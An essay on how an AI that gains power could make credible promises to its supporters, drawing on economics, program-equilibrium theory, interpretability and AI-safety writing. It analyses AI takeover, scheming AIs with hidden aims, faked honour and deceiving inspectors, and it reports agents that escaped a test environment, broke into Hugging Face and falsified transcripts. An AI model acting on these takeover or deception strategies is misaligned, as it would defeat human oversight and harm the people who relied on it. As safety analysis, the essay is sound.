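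This could happen if the AI had a better use for what people own than they do. Suppose the land and power supply of a valley support a town that pays 30 coins a year in tax. If machines using the same land and power would earn the AI 40 coins a year after costs, the AI would be better off without the town. Dictators have seldom been in this position, because land and mines are worth little without people to work them, but landowners sometimes have. Many in the Scottish Highlands evicted their tenants when sheep began to pay better.

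Thompson expects human output to stay valuable because of comparative advantage. An AI might be better than people at making zinc and still leave that work to them, because its computing power would earn more on problems that only it can solve. This argument shows that people would have something to offer, but not that it would be worth more than the land, energy and materials they use. If the AI could build and run another mining machine for less than it costs to keep a miner alive, it could do the mining itself and still work on the harder problems.

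The AI might also expect s to rise. If robots will raise s from 5 to 40 in ten years, a patient AI taxes people until then and then takes everything. People who foresaw this would invest less as the date approached, which would reduce the tax they paid and lead the AI to take everything sooner.

Thompson discusses an AI that needs nothing from people. He thinks it would have little reason to steal from them, though it might harm them in passing, for instance by polluting, and he suggests that people could pay it to do less damage. But it is hard to see what they would pay with if the AI has no use for anything people make.

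### From moderate taxes to kept promises

Even when taxing people is the better option for Thompson's AI, it has not made a bargain with them. They get nothing in exchange for the tax, and the AI limits what it takes only because taking more would reduce its income. Thompson points out that the same reasoning applies to an AI that enslaves people. A patient slave-owner would feed, treat and educate its slaves if that raised their output over the years.

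A promise to one supporter is less secure. Stealing from a whole population reduces the ruler's income because everyone produces less, but cheating one engineer out of 100 coins does not, unless she can do something about it or other people find out. Suppose her work brings the ruler 12 coins a year more than it costs, and she would stop working if the ruler cheated her. At a β of 0.9, her future work is worth 108 coins, more than the 100 she is owed, so the ruler pays her. If she is about to retire, her future work is worth nothing, and the ruler no longer has this reason to pay her, however patient it is.

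Other supporters could give the ruler the missing reason to keep its bargain by reacting on her behalf. Gehlbach and Keefer (2007), in *Investment Without Democracy*, argue that some autocrats build up ruling parties for this purpose. Members of an organised party can act together if the autocrat tries to take one member's assets, so they feel safe enough to invest. An AI ruler's self-interest might likewise protect people who could organise or who would be useful for decades. It would give much less protection to a soldier whose only service was to help the AI into power.

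Thompson suggests that an AI might also choose to bind itself, for example with a fixed tax schedule or a hard cap on its share. If a cap made people confident enough to invest, and this raised the AI's yearly tax from 30 coins to 36, the tax would be worth 360 coins instead of 300 at a β of 0.9. A patient AI therefore has a reason to bind itself, but patience does not give it a way to do so. The cap would work only if people believed in it. Olson's autocrat can overrule any judge in the country, and Thompson does not explain what would stop an AI that nobody can punish from lifting its own cap.

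### Payment in advance

In one of Thompson's cases, people do not need to believe the AI. He adapts it from the economist Peter Leeson's study of trade with bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule. Here the AI has only one chance to deal with a group of people, so it has no future income from them to protect. It will take any surplus they produce, so they produce only enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal. The AI can ignore them and do something else, which is worth I, or pay them now for goods worth E that they will make later, which is worth βE. It pays them if β is at least I/E. If the goods are worth 40 coins to the AI and its best alternative is worth 30, β has to be at least 0.75.

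Under this arrangement, the colonel whose president promised him a ministry would get it before he cleared the square. The president would then have to trust him to act. In Thompson's model, people always deliver because the AI would otherwise take back what it could. But the model leaves out the effort people save by keeping the payment and making nothing, which could tempt them to cheat.

The payment also has to be something the AI cannot take back once it has the goods. Food and medical treatment meet this condition, but money in an account the AI controls does not, and neither does a ministry. And people can bargain by withholding their work only if the AI cannot force them to do it. Thompson himself supposes, in his remarks on slavery, that it might be able to force them.

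### How patience can favour an attack

Patience can make a ruler more dangerous to anyone who can threaten it. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, showed that conflict can become more wasteful as the two sides care more about the future. Their model dealt with the cost of arming and did not allow a settlement. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, added that option and found that a longer future could still make fighting more likely.

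In their model, two sides compete for a prize in every period. They can share it peacefully, but each must then keep paying for weapons to deter the other from attacking. If they fight, they destroy part of that period's prize. The loser is out of the contest for good, so the winner keeps every later prize and no longer needs weapons. In the version that McBride and Skaperdas tested in the laboratory, the prize was 100 points and each side's weapons cost 30 points a period. A fight destroyed 30 points but saved the two sides a combined 60 points in every later period. Fighting therefore has the higher expected value whenever β is above one third.

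The researchers had 72 people play this game in pairs and varied the chance that each round would be followed by another. When the game always ended after one round, players chose to fight 27 per cent of the time. This rose to 63 per cent when the chance of another round was 50 per cent, and to 66 per cent when it was 75 per cent. Since either player could start a fight, the share of pairs that stayed at peace fell from 51 per cent to 13 per cent and then 8 per cent. The longer games were designed to reward fighting, so the results show that people respond to such an incentive, but not how often real rivals face one.

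Repeated-game theory usually gives the opposite result. If two sides will meet many times, each can punish the other for cheating, and a longer future makes the punishment worse. In the repeated-game experiments in Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, a longer expected future significantly reduced opportunism. The two findings are compatible because a cheated partner can retaliate in the next round, but an eliminated rival cannot. *The Costs of Conflict* also argues that if heavily armed sides do more damage when they fight, which seems likely, cooperation is more probable than McBride and Skaperdas's model implies.

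An AI ruler's supporters could fall into either situation. Engineers who run its power stations can hurt it mainly by leaving, and it will need them next year, so patience is a reason to treat them well. A general who could lead a coup is more like the rival in the model. Suppose guarding against him costs the AI 5 coins a year more than his services are worth, and getting rid of him would cost 40 coins once. At a β of 0.8, the later savings are worth 20 coins, so the AI keeps him. At a β of 0.95, they are worth 95 coins, so it gets rid of him.

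### Whether an AI would expect to stay in power

Even a patient ruler has less reason to invest in the future if it may lose power. In the tax example, an AI with a β of 0.99 would still steal everything if its risk of losing power were above about 26 per cent a year. The human autocrats in the study by Clague and colleagues had a 32 per cent chance of facing a coup attempt in their first year, although some attempts failed.

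An AI's prospects might be worse, because developers keep replacing their models with better ones. *Making deals with early schemers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes an imaginary AI with hidden goals working inside an AI company in March 2028. By December the company has deployed a more capable successor. The essay argues that an early system like this should expect its successors to make it obsolete. A developer might store its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and could run it again one day. But an AI can't govern while it is in storage, so its survival wouldn't help supporters waiting for it to pay them.

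An AI that expected to be replaced would, like Olson's ruler with a year to go, have reason to take what it could while it could. It might still hold back. The AI in Redwood Research's story never tries to seize power because it knows that it would probably fail. An AI might also care more about its goals than about its own time in charge, in which case a successor with the same goals would be as good as an heir. Redwood Research doubts that this would happen often. If training produces misaligned goals more or less at random, two generations of AI will probably want different things, and an AI that cares about its own welfare gains nothing from a successor's victory.

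Redwood Research proposes that people set money aside for such an AI in return for its help, invest most of it, and release it once they could check whether the AI had cooperated. According to the essay, late payment would suit an AI that does not discount the future heavily. But a very patient AI could still expect only a short time in power. People would then be unwise to accept long-term promises from it, even though it would be a good recipient of them.

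An AI that had taken control from its developers could stop them from replacing it, but it might not be able to stop other people or AI systems from building something more capable. To keep up, it might have to build its own successor, which its supporters might not regard as the same ruler. Its time horizon would be longest if it had no rivals, but its supporters would then have no rival to turn to.

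### How language models trade present against future money

Researchers have begun to measure patience in language models with a test that behavioural economists use on people, a choice between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) explains that the test separates patience from effort, attention and planning. Researchers can fit a curve to the choices to show how quickly a reward loses value with delay.

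The shape of the discount curve matters as well as its steepness. A ruler with a constant β discounts every year of delay by the same proportion, while a hyperbolic discounter discounts steeply over the near future and more gently after that. In an experiment in *Utility Engineering* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o chose between $1,000 immediately and other sums up to 60 months later, and a hyperbolic curve fitted its choices closely. Among models that gave consistent answers, such curves fitted larger models better than smaller ones. The paper reads this as a sign that larger models put considerable weight on the future.

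A ruler that discounts hyperbolically can sincerely promise to pay and then change its mind when the payment is due. In the usual hyperbolic formula, 100 coins due in D days are worth 100/(1 + kD) today, and a higher k means less patience. Suppose a ruler with a k of 0.002 will owe a supporter 100 coins in two years. Paying will bring it cooperation worth 120 coins 180 days later. Today, the ruler values the cooperation at 42.6 coins and the money at 40.7, so it intends to pay. When the payment is due, it values the money at 100 coins and the cooperation at 88, so it would rather keep the money. A ruler with a constant β would not change its mind, because the payment and the cooperation are always 180 days apart.

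It is doubtful, though, that today's models have stable time preferences for these tests to measure. *Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven language models with people in 53 countries and found that the models grouped at the patient end. But four models' answers implied a β above 1, as if they preferred to receive the same sum later. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that several models steered towards sadness did not consistently choose the later payment more often as the reward for waiting rose, and that the pattern varied widely between model families. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model that had just completed such a test wrote that it had no use for money and had estimated how a typical person would answer. A model's account of its own workings is not reliable evidence, but this one is plausible because models are trained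 on so much human writing about money. If it is correct, these studies partly measure what models have learned about people's patience.

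## The view that an AI could prove it will keep its word

A ruler's patience reassures supporters only if they can detect it. A colonel deciding whether to clear a square of protesters can study the president's record, but he cannot inspect the president's intentions to learn what the president will do months later. Rulers who needed to be believed have therefore sworn oaths, handed over hostages and married into each other's families.

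Because an AI is a program, its supporters could in principle check it in ways that nobody can check a president. They could search the program for plans to cheat. They could run copies of it through a thousand simulations in which a promised payment comes due and count how often it paid, although a copy might detect that it was being tested. They could also insist on hardware that reports which program it is running, so that the AI could not show them one program and rule with another.

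Such proof could make a ruler's promises much more valuable. In the earlier example of a promise of 100 coins, making the ruler immortal and impossible to overthrow raised the promise's value only from 45 coins to 50. Proof that the ruler would choose to pay would raise it from 45 to 90, even if the ruler could still lose power. A challenger with such proof could also commit to keeping its backers, which would remove a human incumbent's advantage.

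### Programs that read each other

The theory behind this view begins with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose an AI ruler and a company that runs power stations each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 coins, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 coins and the other gets nothing. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and each gets 1 coin instead of 3. In the one-shot version they never meet again, so neither can punish the other later, and even a patient player has no future payoff to gain by cooperating.

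*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz 2004) modifies the game so that players submit computer programs to choose for them, and each program can read the other's text before choosing. The idea goes back to John von Neumann's point in the 1940s that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

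If the ruler and the company both submit this program, the texts match and each gets 3 coins. If the ruler submits anything else, the texts differ, the company's program defects, and the ruler gets 1 coin at most. The same holds for the company, so neither can gain by switching. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium. Cheating fails because it requires submitting a different program, which the other side's program detects before it acts.

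The rule is fragile because it compares the programs' text and ignores what they do. One extra space is enough to make two otherwise identical programs defect against each other. Two players who want to cooperate but wrote their programs separately will almost certainly fail. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) calls such programs CliqueBots, since they cooperate only with exact copies of themselves.

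Proof of its intentions would make an AI ruler's promises believable, but the deal could still be a bad one for the other side. Tennenholtz proved that programs of this type can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself alone, which is 1 coin in this game. Suppose both programs specify that the company always cooperates while the ruler cooperates 40 per cent of the time. The company then averages 1.2 coins and the ruler 4.2. The company has no reason to back out, because it would get only 1 coin if it did.

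Tennenholtz also points out that the computer running the programs only selects the moves and need not have the authority to carry them out. This hardly matters in an online auction, but a ruler's program could select "pay the colonel" and the ruler, who also controls the treasury, could still withhold the money.

### Cooperation by proof

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues removed the need for matching texts. Their program FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the rules of proof yield only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that will defect, so no program can exploit it.

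Two FairBots would also cooperate with each other, though this is less obvious. The ruler's FairBot has to prove that the company's will cooperate, which depends on whether the company's can prove the same about the ruler's. Despite this circularity, both searches for a proof succeed because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from the 1950s. Suppose a proof system can establish that a statement would be true if it were provable. According to the theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself.

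If there is a proof that both FairBots cooperate, each FairBot will find it and cooperate, because the proof shows that the other will cooperate. So if the statement "both FairBots cooperate" is provable, it is true. The proof system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove the statement itself. Both FairBots find that proof and cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages.

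Small changes to the rule can reverse the result. If two programs each cooperate unless they can prove that the other will defect, both defect, even though this rule sounds more trusting than FairBot's. The same argument applies to the statement "both programs defect", so each program proves that the other will defect and therefore defects.

Proof searches can also take a very long time. A faster method is to simulate the other program and copy what it does. To stop two such programs from simulating each other for ever, each cooperates without running a simulation in a small share of cases, say 5 per cent. A chain of simulations then ends after about 20 steps on average. An opponent that always defects gets 5 coins in those cases and 1 coin otherwise, or 1.2 on average, much less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, the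 method becomes unmanageable with three players. Each simulation then starts 1.9 new ones on average, so their number keeps growing. Programs that draw on the same random numbers can avoid this by all stopping together, but the difficulty is relevant to a ruler who has to satisfy many supporters at once.

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that these methods require each side to understand the other's mind, so two superintelligent AIs could use them but humans could not. That is right for the simultaneous game, because each side must read the other's program and people cannot submit a readable one of their own. A promise of later payment requires less, because the colonel acts first and in the open. A ruler with the rule "pay if the square is clear" would have to check only the square. Only the colonel would need to read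 the other side's program, so the essay's objection depends on whether he could.

### Language models that read each other's code

Until recently, research on these games dealt mostly with programs that people wrote by hand. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models both read and write the programs. To test reading, they took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public software library. Each model saw a strategy's code and had to predict whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated.

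OpenAI's o4-mini did best, getting 88 per cent right, and still got 84 per cent after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a random string. Mistral Small, one of the smaller models, scored only 40 per cent when it answered at once and 80 per cent when it reasoned step by step first. The models did worse on strategies that involve chance. All of them are old now, and newer ones would probably score higher. But a supporter who relied on o4-mini would have misjudged about one program in eight, even though the strategies came from researchers who had no reason to mislead a reader.

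For the writing test, copies of the Chinese model Kimi K2 played against each other over ten stages. At each stage, each copy wrote a program to play ten rounds, and from the second stage on it could first read its opponent's previous program. The researchers told some copies simply to maximise their own payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to use deception where it helped.

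The deceptive copies were the only ones that often wrote code designed to mislead, but they did not score much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated a population in which successful types spread, and found that being able to read each other's code did not reliably make honesty the winning strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive one were both stable. In a more complicated coin-collecting game on a grid, the plain payoff-maximisers drove out the other two types.

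The programs also analysed their opponents' code much less after the first stage, and mainly responded to how the opponent had played. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models settled on simple reciprocal strategies like those that sustain cooperation in ordinary repeated games. Repetition therefore seems to explain much of the cooperation, so the experiment is weak evidence about a ruler's one-off promise.

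The models could also replace their programs at every stage, and a ruler that can do the same is bound only until its next rewrite. Only the short programs were open to inspection, while Kimi K2 itself was as opaque as any other language model. This suggests an easier route for an AI ruler, which could hand a particular decision to a small program that people can read without opening its own workings to inspection.

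Proving how small programs will behave is becoming easier. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) takes eight programs, including one that always cooperates and one that always defects, and proves what happens in every pairing. Lean, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument, verified the results. An agent built on Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, wrote some of the proofs. For programs too complicated for this method, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters that read another player's policy and judge what it will do. This is more practical, but an approximate interpreter can be fooled, and FairBot is safe from exploitation only because it requires a proof that the other player will cooperate.

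### Attestation, escrow and enforcers

Outside these games, an AI ruler would need a way to connect a readable program to real payments. Several devices might help, and each proves something different.

Attestation proves which program a machine is running. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip. When the machine loads a program, the chip computes the program's fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one character, and signs it with the key. Supporters can then compare the signed fingerprint with that of the program they examined. A related technique, provable inference, is meant to show that a particular answer came from a particular model. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists progress on it among the team's research.

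A ruler that controlled the hardware could defeat attestation. If it ran the chip factory, it could learn the keys and sign any fingerprint. It could leave the attested program running but ignore its output, or feed the program false reports that the square was never cleared. It could also replace the program in August, and an uncompromised chip would then show the colonel only that the program containing his promise was no longer running. Attestation is therefore most useful while people still make the chips and control the machines, which is also when an AI depends on them most.

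Escrow proves that the money exists and that the ruler no longer controls it. The ruler hands 100 coins to a third party, who will pay the colonel once the colonel has cleared the square. Redwood Research's proposal to set money aside for a cooperative AI uses the same arrangement, but the AI is the one being paid. An automatic contract replaces the third party with a program, often one that thousands of computers run jointly so that no single owner can stop the payment.

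The ruler's later wishes then matter to the colonel only if the ruler can interfere with the escrow. If he thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of interference, the promise is worth 80 coins to him instead of 45. A ruler who controls the courts can order the third party to return the money. One who controls the currency can print so much of it that 100 coins buy very little, and one who controls the police can confiscate the payment after the colonel collects it. An automatic contract is harder to stop, but it relies on a report of whether the square is clear, and the ruler may control whoever provides that report.

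Escrow is also expensive. A ruler with 1,000 coins a year who promised 100 to each of ten supporters would have to lock up a full year's revenue. A challenger has a worse problem, because it cannot deposit a treasury it has not yet captured. Escrow also cannot secure many of the rewards that matter most to a ruler's inner circle, such as Enrile's freedom.

A jointly built enforcer would be stronger proof, if building one is possible. The MIRI essay suggests that two superintelligent AIs that distrusted each other could supervise the construction of a third and hand over power to it in small steps, until it could carry out their deal itself. Small steps limit the damage from cheating, because if each side hands over its resources in 20 equal parts, a side that stops halfway gains at most about one part. The essay compares this to two rulers who form an alliance by marrying and having a child,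 except that the AIs would understand their creation in detail.

The enforcer might be able to guarantee the colonel's ministry and safety as well as his money. To do that, it would need enough force to compel the ruler, and the people who helped build it would have to be sure it would use that force as agreed. If the AI ruler understood the design better than they did, it could leave a flaw that would let it regain control later. It could also hold back some of its forces during the handover. If everything went well, the ruler could no longer undo the arrangement, but its supporters would depend on the enforcer's intentions instead of the ruler's, and would have to be able to tell what those intentions were.

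### Whether anyone can read the program

The main objection to this view is that people cannot read the program of a real AI. The programs in these games are short and make one decision, while a large language model consists of billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, and no single number encodes an instruction such as "pay the colonel". The MIRI essay adds that no known theorem is both provable for an AI acting in an unpredictable world and strong enough to mean that the AI will treat people well. Supporters would have to rely on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks.

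Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain its models fully, by breaking them into components and describing how these produce behaviour, but this has proved difficult. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. The team has had more success in translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools in its products, but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be its main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had moved away from complete explanations a year earlier, as it described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

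The Jacobian lens, one of the newer tools, identifies concepts that a model is representing partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Such a lens might reveal that a ruler was thinking about betrayal while it talked about loyalty. It would be less useful if the ruler had not yet thought about betrayal. The colonel needs to know in March what the ruler will decide in September, and the ruler may not have thought about September yet.

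Reading the reasoning a model writes down is the easiest way to follow its thinking, but it is becoming less informative. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could get worse as AI develops.

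A break-in in July 2026 showed how little evidence inspectors may have. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators from Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written, and that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated. As far as the published reports show, nobody examined the main model's internal activity, and the investigators could not question it afterwards. Better tools would not have helped investigators who had no access to the model, and an AI ruler could deny inspectors the same access.

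Even willing developers struggle to show that a model has no hidden aims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment (aims that conflict with what people intended) that affects its models' behaviour generally. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of how the current models were trained, and tests of those models. It acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that some misalignment may appear only in certain situations and be harder to find than expected. An AI ruler's supporters would have most to fear from misalignment that appears only in certain situations, because the AI might be loyal to them except when it no longer needed them.

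Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low. They thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

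The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it removed nothing. METR's reassurance relied on the AI's limited abilities, but an AI able to govern would have far greater ones. Supporters of an AI ruler would therefore need the kind of direct evidence about its aims that METR found lacking.

Inspection is also better at exposing a bad promise than at confirming a good one. In *Whatever the Odds*, Henry (2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment but thinks that a failure to find any "tells us little". How much a clean result should reassure supporters depends on how often the inspection catches dishonest AIs. Suppose they think an AI is as likely to be dishonest as honest, and the inspection never accuses an honest AI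 but catches 60 per cent of dishonest ones. A clean result raises their confidence that the AI is honest from 50 to 71 per cent. If the inspection caught 95 per cent of dishonest AIs, a clean result would raise it to 95 per cent. Nobody can yet say what that rate would be for an AI more capable than any inspected so far. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control.

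### What inspection would have to achieve

The MIRI essay is pessimistic about bargains with AI, but it describes what would make them work. People would have to be able to examine a young AI and work out how it would make choices once it became far more powerful. They would also have to be prepared to refuse it power if they did not like what they found, because an AI that expected to get power anyway would gain nothing by being the sort that keeps its promises.

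Researchers could test for progress towards such proof by having one team train some models to keep a promise in all circumstances and others to break it under a condition that has not yet arisen, such as no longer needing the person they made it to. A second team would then try to tell the models apart without knowing the condition or waiting for it to occur. The view that an AI could prove its intentions would be much stronger if inspectors could do this reliably, even when the models knew about the inspection and tried to evade it. The inspectors would also have to succeed with models more capable than themselves, using tools that the models had not designed.

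Some promises would need a smaller technical advance. An AI ruler could place money beyond its own reach and have a short, proven program control its release. Anthropic's red team reports that language models are making it feasible to verify much larger pieces of software, so the program might not have to be very simple. The colonel could then be fairly sure of his 100 coins without understanding the ruler. He would still need to know the ruler's aims to judge whether he would get the ministry and be safe once he held it.

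## The view that people could never believe a powerful AI's promise

Supporters who cannot inspect an AI's program have to rely on what it says and how it has behaved. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that neither is good evidence about an AI that will become far more powerful than its supporters. They wrote *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, the MIRI essay from the previous section, for the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

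They imagine a young AI that does not care what people want but could grow into a superintelligence. People can still switch it off, but they offer to let it grow if it promises to spend a large share of the universe's resources on a future that people would like. This is the extreme form of the colonel's problem, in which the AI no longer needs people's help once they have given it.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people could make such a deal but shouldn't, because the AI probably wouldn't value keeping promises for its own sake, and once it was supreme nobody could punish it for breaking them. The second reason applies fully only to promises due after the AI has stopped needing people. Until then, it has the selfish reason to keep its promises that Olson and Thompson describe.

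### Honour as a human shortcut

An AI with no selfish reason to keep a promise might still keep it out of honour, as some people do. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this. In their account, people evolved to keep promises because a good reputation is useful among people who will deal with each other again. Keeping only the promises that affected their reputation would have been a greater evolutionary advantage, but evolution could not easily produce so precise a rule. It produced a general dislike of lying and cheating instead, which is why some people keep their word even when it means dying. An AI could get the same benefits by working out when it needed a good reputation. Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights in training, is unlikely to produce the same general dislike in an AI.

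But AI systems learn from human writing, and developers then train them to be honest, so they might acquire honour by imitation, however people came to have it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a weaker AI might keep its deals, especially if it has learned to talk like an honourable person and this persona still controls much of what it does. They expect the persona to lose control as the AI becomes superintelligent. In their view, even if developers successfully trained an AI to keep deals, the mature AI would have some odd goal only loosely related to deals, much as evolution left people with a taste for ice cream. Researchers can test whether today's weaker models keep promises, but they cannot settle from those tests whether a superintelligence would still do so.

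*Honorable AI*, a more hopeful essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes that people find an honourable AI of roughly human ability and offer it half the universe. In return, the AI would promise to stop anyone else from building such systems for 1,000 years and to leave people the other half. An AI that never lies could not falsely accept the offer. If it could also turn itself into something that would carry out a decision, and it preferred the deal to nothing, it would commit itself and then truthfully say yes. According to the essay, some people already have both traits, and a mind with them would be much easier to obtain than one that shared human values.

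People would still have to recognise such a mind. The essay concedes that dishonourable AIs would also say yes if asked for a promise, so asking only helps if the AI is already honourable. It also casts doubt on training AIs directly on tests of integrity, because nearly all those that looked honourable would probably break their word when it mattered. It suggests studying an AI's record and what it has written about strange hypothetical bargains, and rejecting the AI if any doubt remains. An AI that knew people were looking for honour would have a reason to fake it, and a comment on *Honorable AI* notes that the plan seems to need a way to detect lies about the deal.

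### Deals that the stronger side broke

People often break their promises once they become much stronger than the other side. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of European colonists who made treaties with Native American peoples, then drove some of them off their treaty lands when those peoples could no longer resist. The colonists were in effect playing the last round of a repeated game, after which nobody could retaliate. They also had no spotless reputation to protect.

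Another of their examples is closer to the position of a ruler's supporter. The East India Company offered to help Mir Jafar, who commanded Bengal's army, become the Nawab, or ruler, of Bengal. He got the title in 1757, but the Company soon held the real power. It removed him in 1760 and reinstated him in 1763, after going to war with his replacement. The Company technically kept its promise, but Mir Jafar held office only while he was useful to it.

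Yudkowsky and Soares concede that there are counterexamples. Europeans mostly kept some of their treaties, and many rulers have rewarded even foreign supporters generously. Nobody has counted the cases on each side, so we know that betrayal happens but not how often. In the treaty cases, the stronger party also wanted the land itself, and Thompson's patient AI would do better to steal in that situation. A ruler that owed its supporters only a small part of its wealth would be less tempted. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about honour, we can't infer much about AI from the generous rulers, because their generosity may have depended on feelings that an AI would lack.

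### Why keepers and breakers get the same treatment

The central step of the argument holds whether or not AIs have honour. Suppose a reckless developer is two months from building a superintelligence that would destroy both humanity and a rival company's AI. The rival's AI badly wants a deal with people, really can bind itself to keep one, and announces that it has bound itself. An AI that was lying, or mistaken about itself, would make the same announcement. People cannot tell these cases apart, so they must trust all such AIs or none.

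The AI then gains nothing by being trustworthy. As *Can't we make the AI promise to be friendly?*, a shorter page in the book's supplement, puts it, "humanity treats betrayers and dealkeepers alike". Suppose an AI promises people 500 of the 1,000 coins it will control if they let it take power. If people trust every AI that makes this promise, an AI that keeps it ends up with 500 coins and an AI that breaks it ends up with 1,000. If people trust none of them, both kinds of AI get nothing.

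Even a limited ability to tell honest AIs from dishonest ones would change this. Suppose people use the inspection from the previous section, which never accuses an honest AI and catches 60 per cent of dishonest ones. An AI that will keep its promise is now sure of 500 coins. One that will break it has a 40 per cent chance of 1,000, or 400 on average, so an AI that could choose in advance which kind to be would choose to keep its promise. In this example, an AI does better by being honest whenever the chance of catching a dishonest one is greater than the share of its gains it has promised away. If the AI had promised only 100 of its 1,000 coins, the inspection would need to catch just over 10 per cent of dishonest AIs.

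Yudkowsky and Soares do not make this calculation, and they doubt that people could understand an AI well enough to bind it as two FairBots bind each other. The AI might offer theories and tools for reading its mind, but people would not know whether these worked. An AI that was not very intelligent might be wrong about what it would choose later, while a very intelligent one could probably fool people. An inspection that caught 60 per cent of ordinary dishonest AIs might catch none that had studied it.

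### The used-car market

Yudkowsky and Soares compare people in this position to someone buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one is worth nothing. Every seller asks $8,000 and insists that his car works. If q is the share of sellers who are honest, the buyer gains 10,000q − 8,000 dollars on average, so buying is worthwhile only if q is above 0.8. If q is 0.9, he gains $1,000 on average, and if it is 0.7, he loses $1,000. A sensible buyer who believes q is below 0.8 will refuse every car, so honest sellers lose sales too.

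The buyer's position is worse if sellers can tell who knows how to check a car. Suppose that out of 100 sellers, 50 always sell sound cars and 10 always sell broken ones. The other 40 sell sound cars to mechanics and broken ones to everyone else. A buyer who asks mechanics will hear that 90 of the 100 sold them a sound car, and will expect to gain $1,000. If he is not a mechanic, only 50 of the sellers will sell him a sound car, and he will lose $3,000 on average.

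Yudkowsky and Soares think a real AI would probably resemble the 40 sellers, keeping deals with those who could tell whether it would keep them and cheating those who couldn't. An AI ruler's record might then mislead its supporters. The ruler could keep every promise to rival AIs that were able to analyse it and still cheat the colonel. He would learn more from how it had treated people who, like him, couldn't tell whether it would keep its word, and whom it no longer needed.

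### Promises that an immature AI makes

Even if people could read a young AI's mind and confirm that its promise was sincere, the AI might later outgrow it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that most adults do not feel bound by what they promised at the age of four. They warn against taking the analogy too far, but they think people should treat the weaker AI and the superintelligence it becomes as different persons. Supporters would have to predict the choices of a mind that does not exist yet, which seems much harder than judging whether the present one is sincere.

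*Honorable AI* replies that an AI improving itself has an easier task than people trying to build a friendly AI from scratch. It could test each change on copies of itself, and it might not need to change much, because a system as able as the best humans could probably take over if it could copy itself and run 100 times faster. But the essay also predicts that most people would accidentally ruin their own values if they could improve themselves in this way. Under the essay's plan, the AI's promise might have to survive more than a million years of the AI's own experience.

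The colonel needs the president's promise to last only from March to September. This objection would apply less to an established AI ruler whose abilities were changing slowly than to a new one whose abilities were about to grow enormously. But six months can be a long time in AI development. In Redwood Research's story about an AI company, a more capable model replaces its predecessor within nine months.

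### A small chance of a very large reward

The buyer needs a q above 0.8 only because the car costs $8,000. If it cost $100, buying would be worthwhile at any q above 0.01. An AI might therefore win over people who hardly trusted it by promising them a huge reward for a small service. An official promised a thousand years' salary for signing one document might sign it even if she thought the chance of payment was only 1 per cent.

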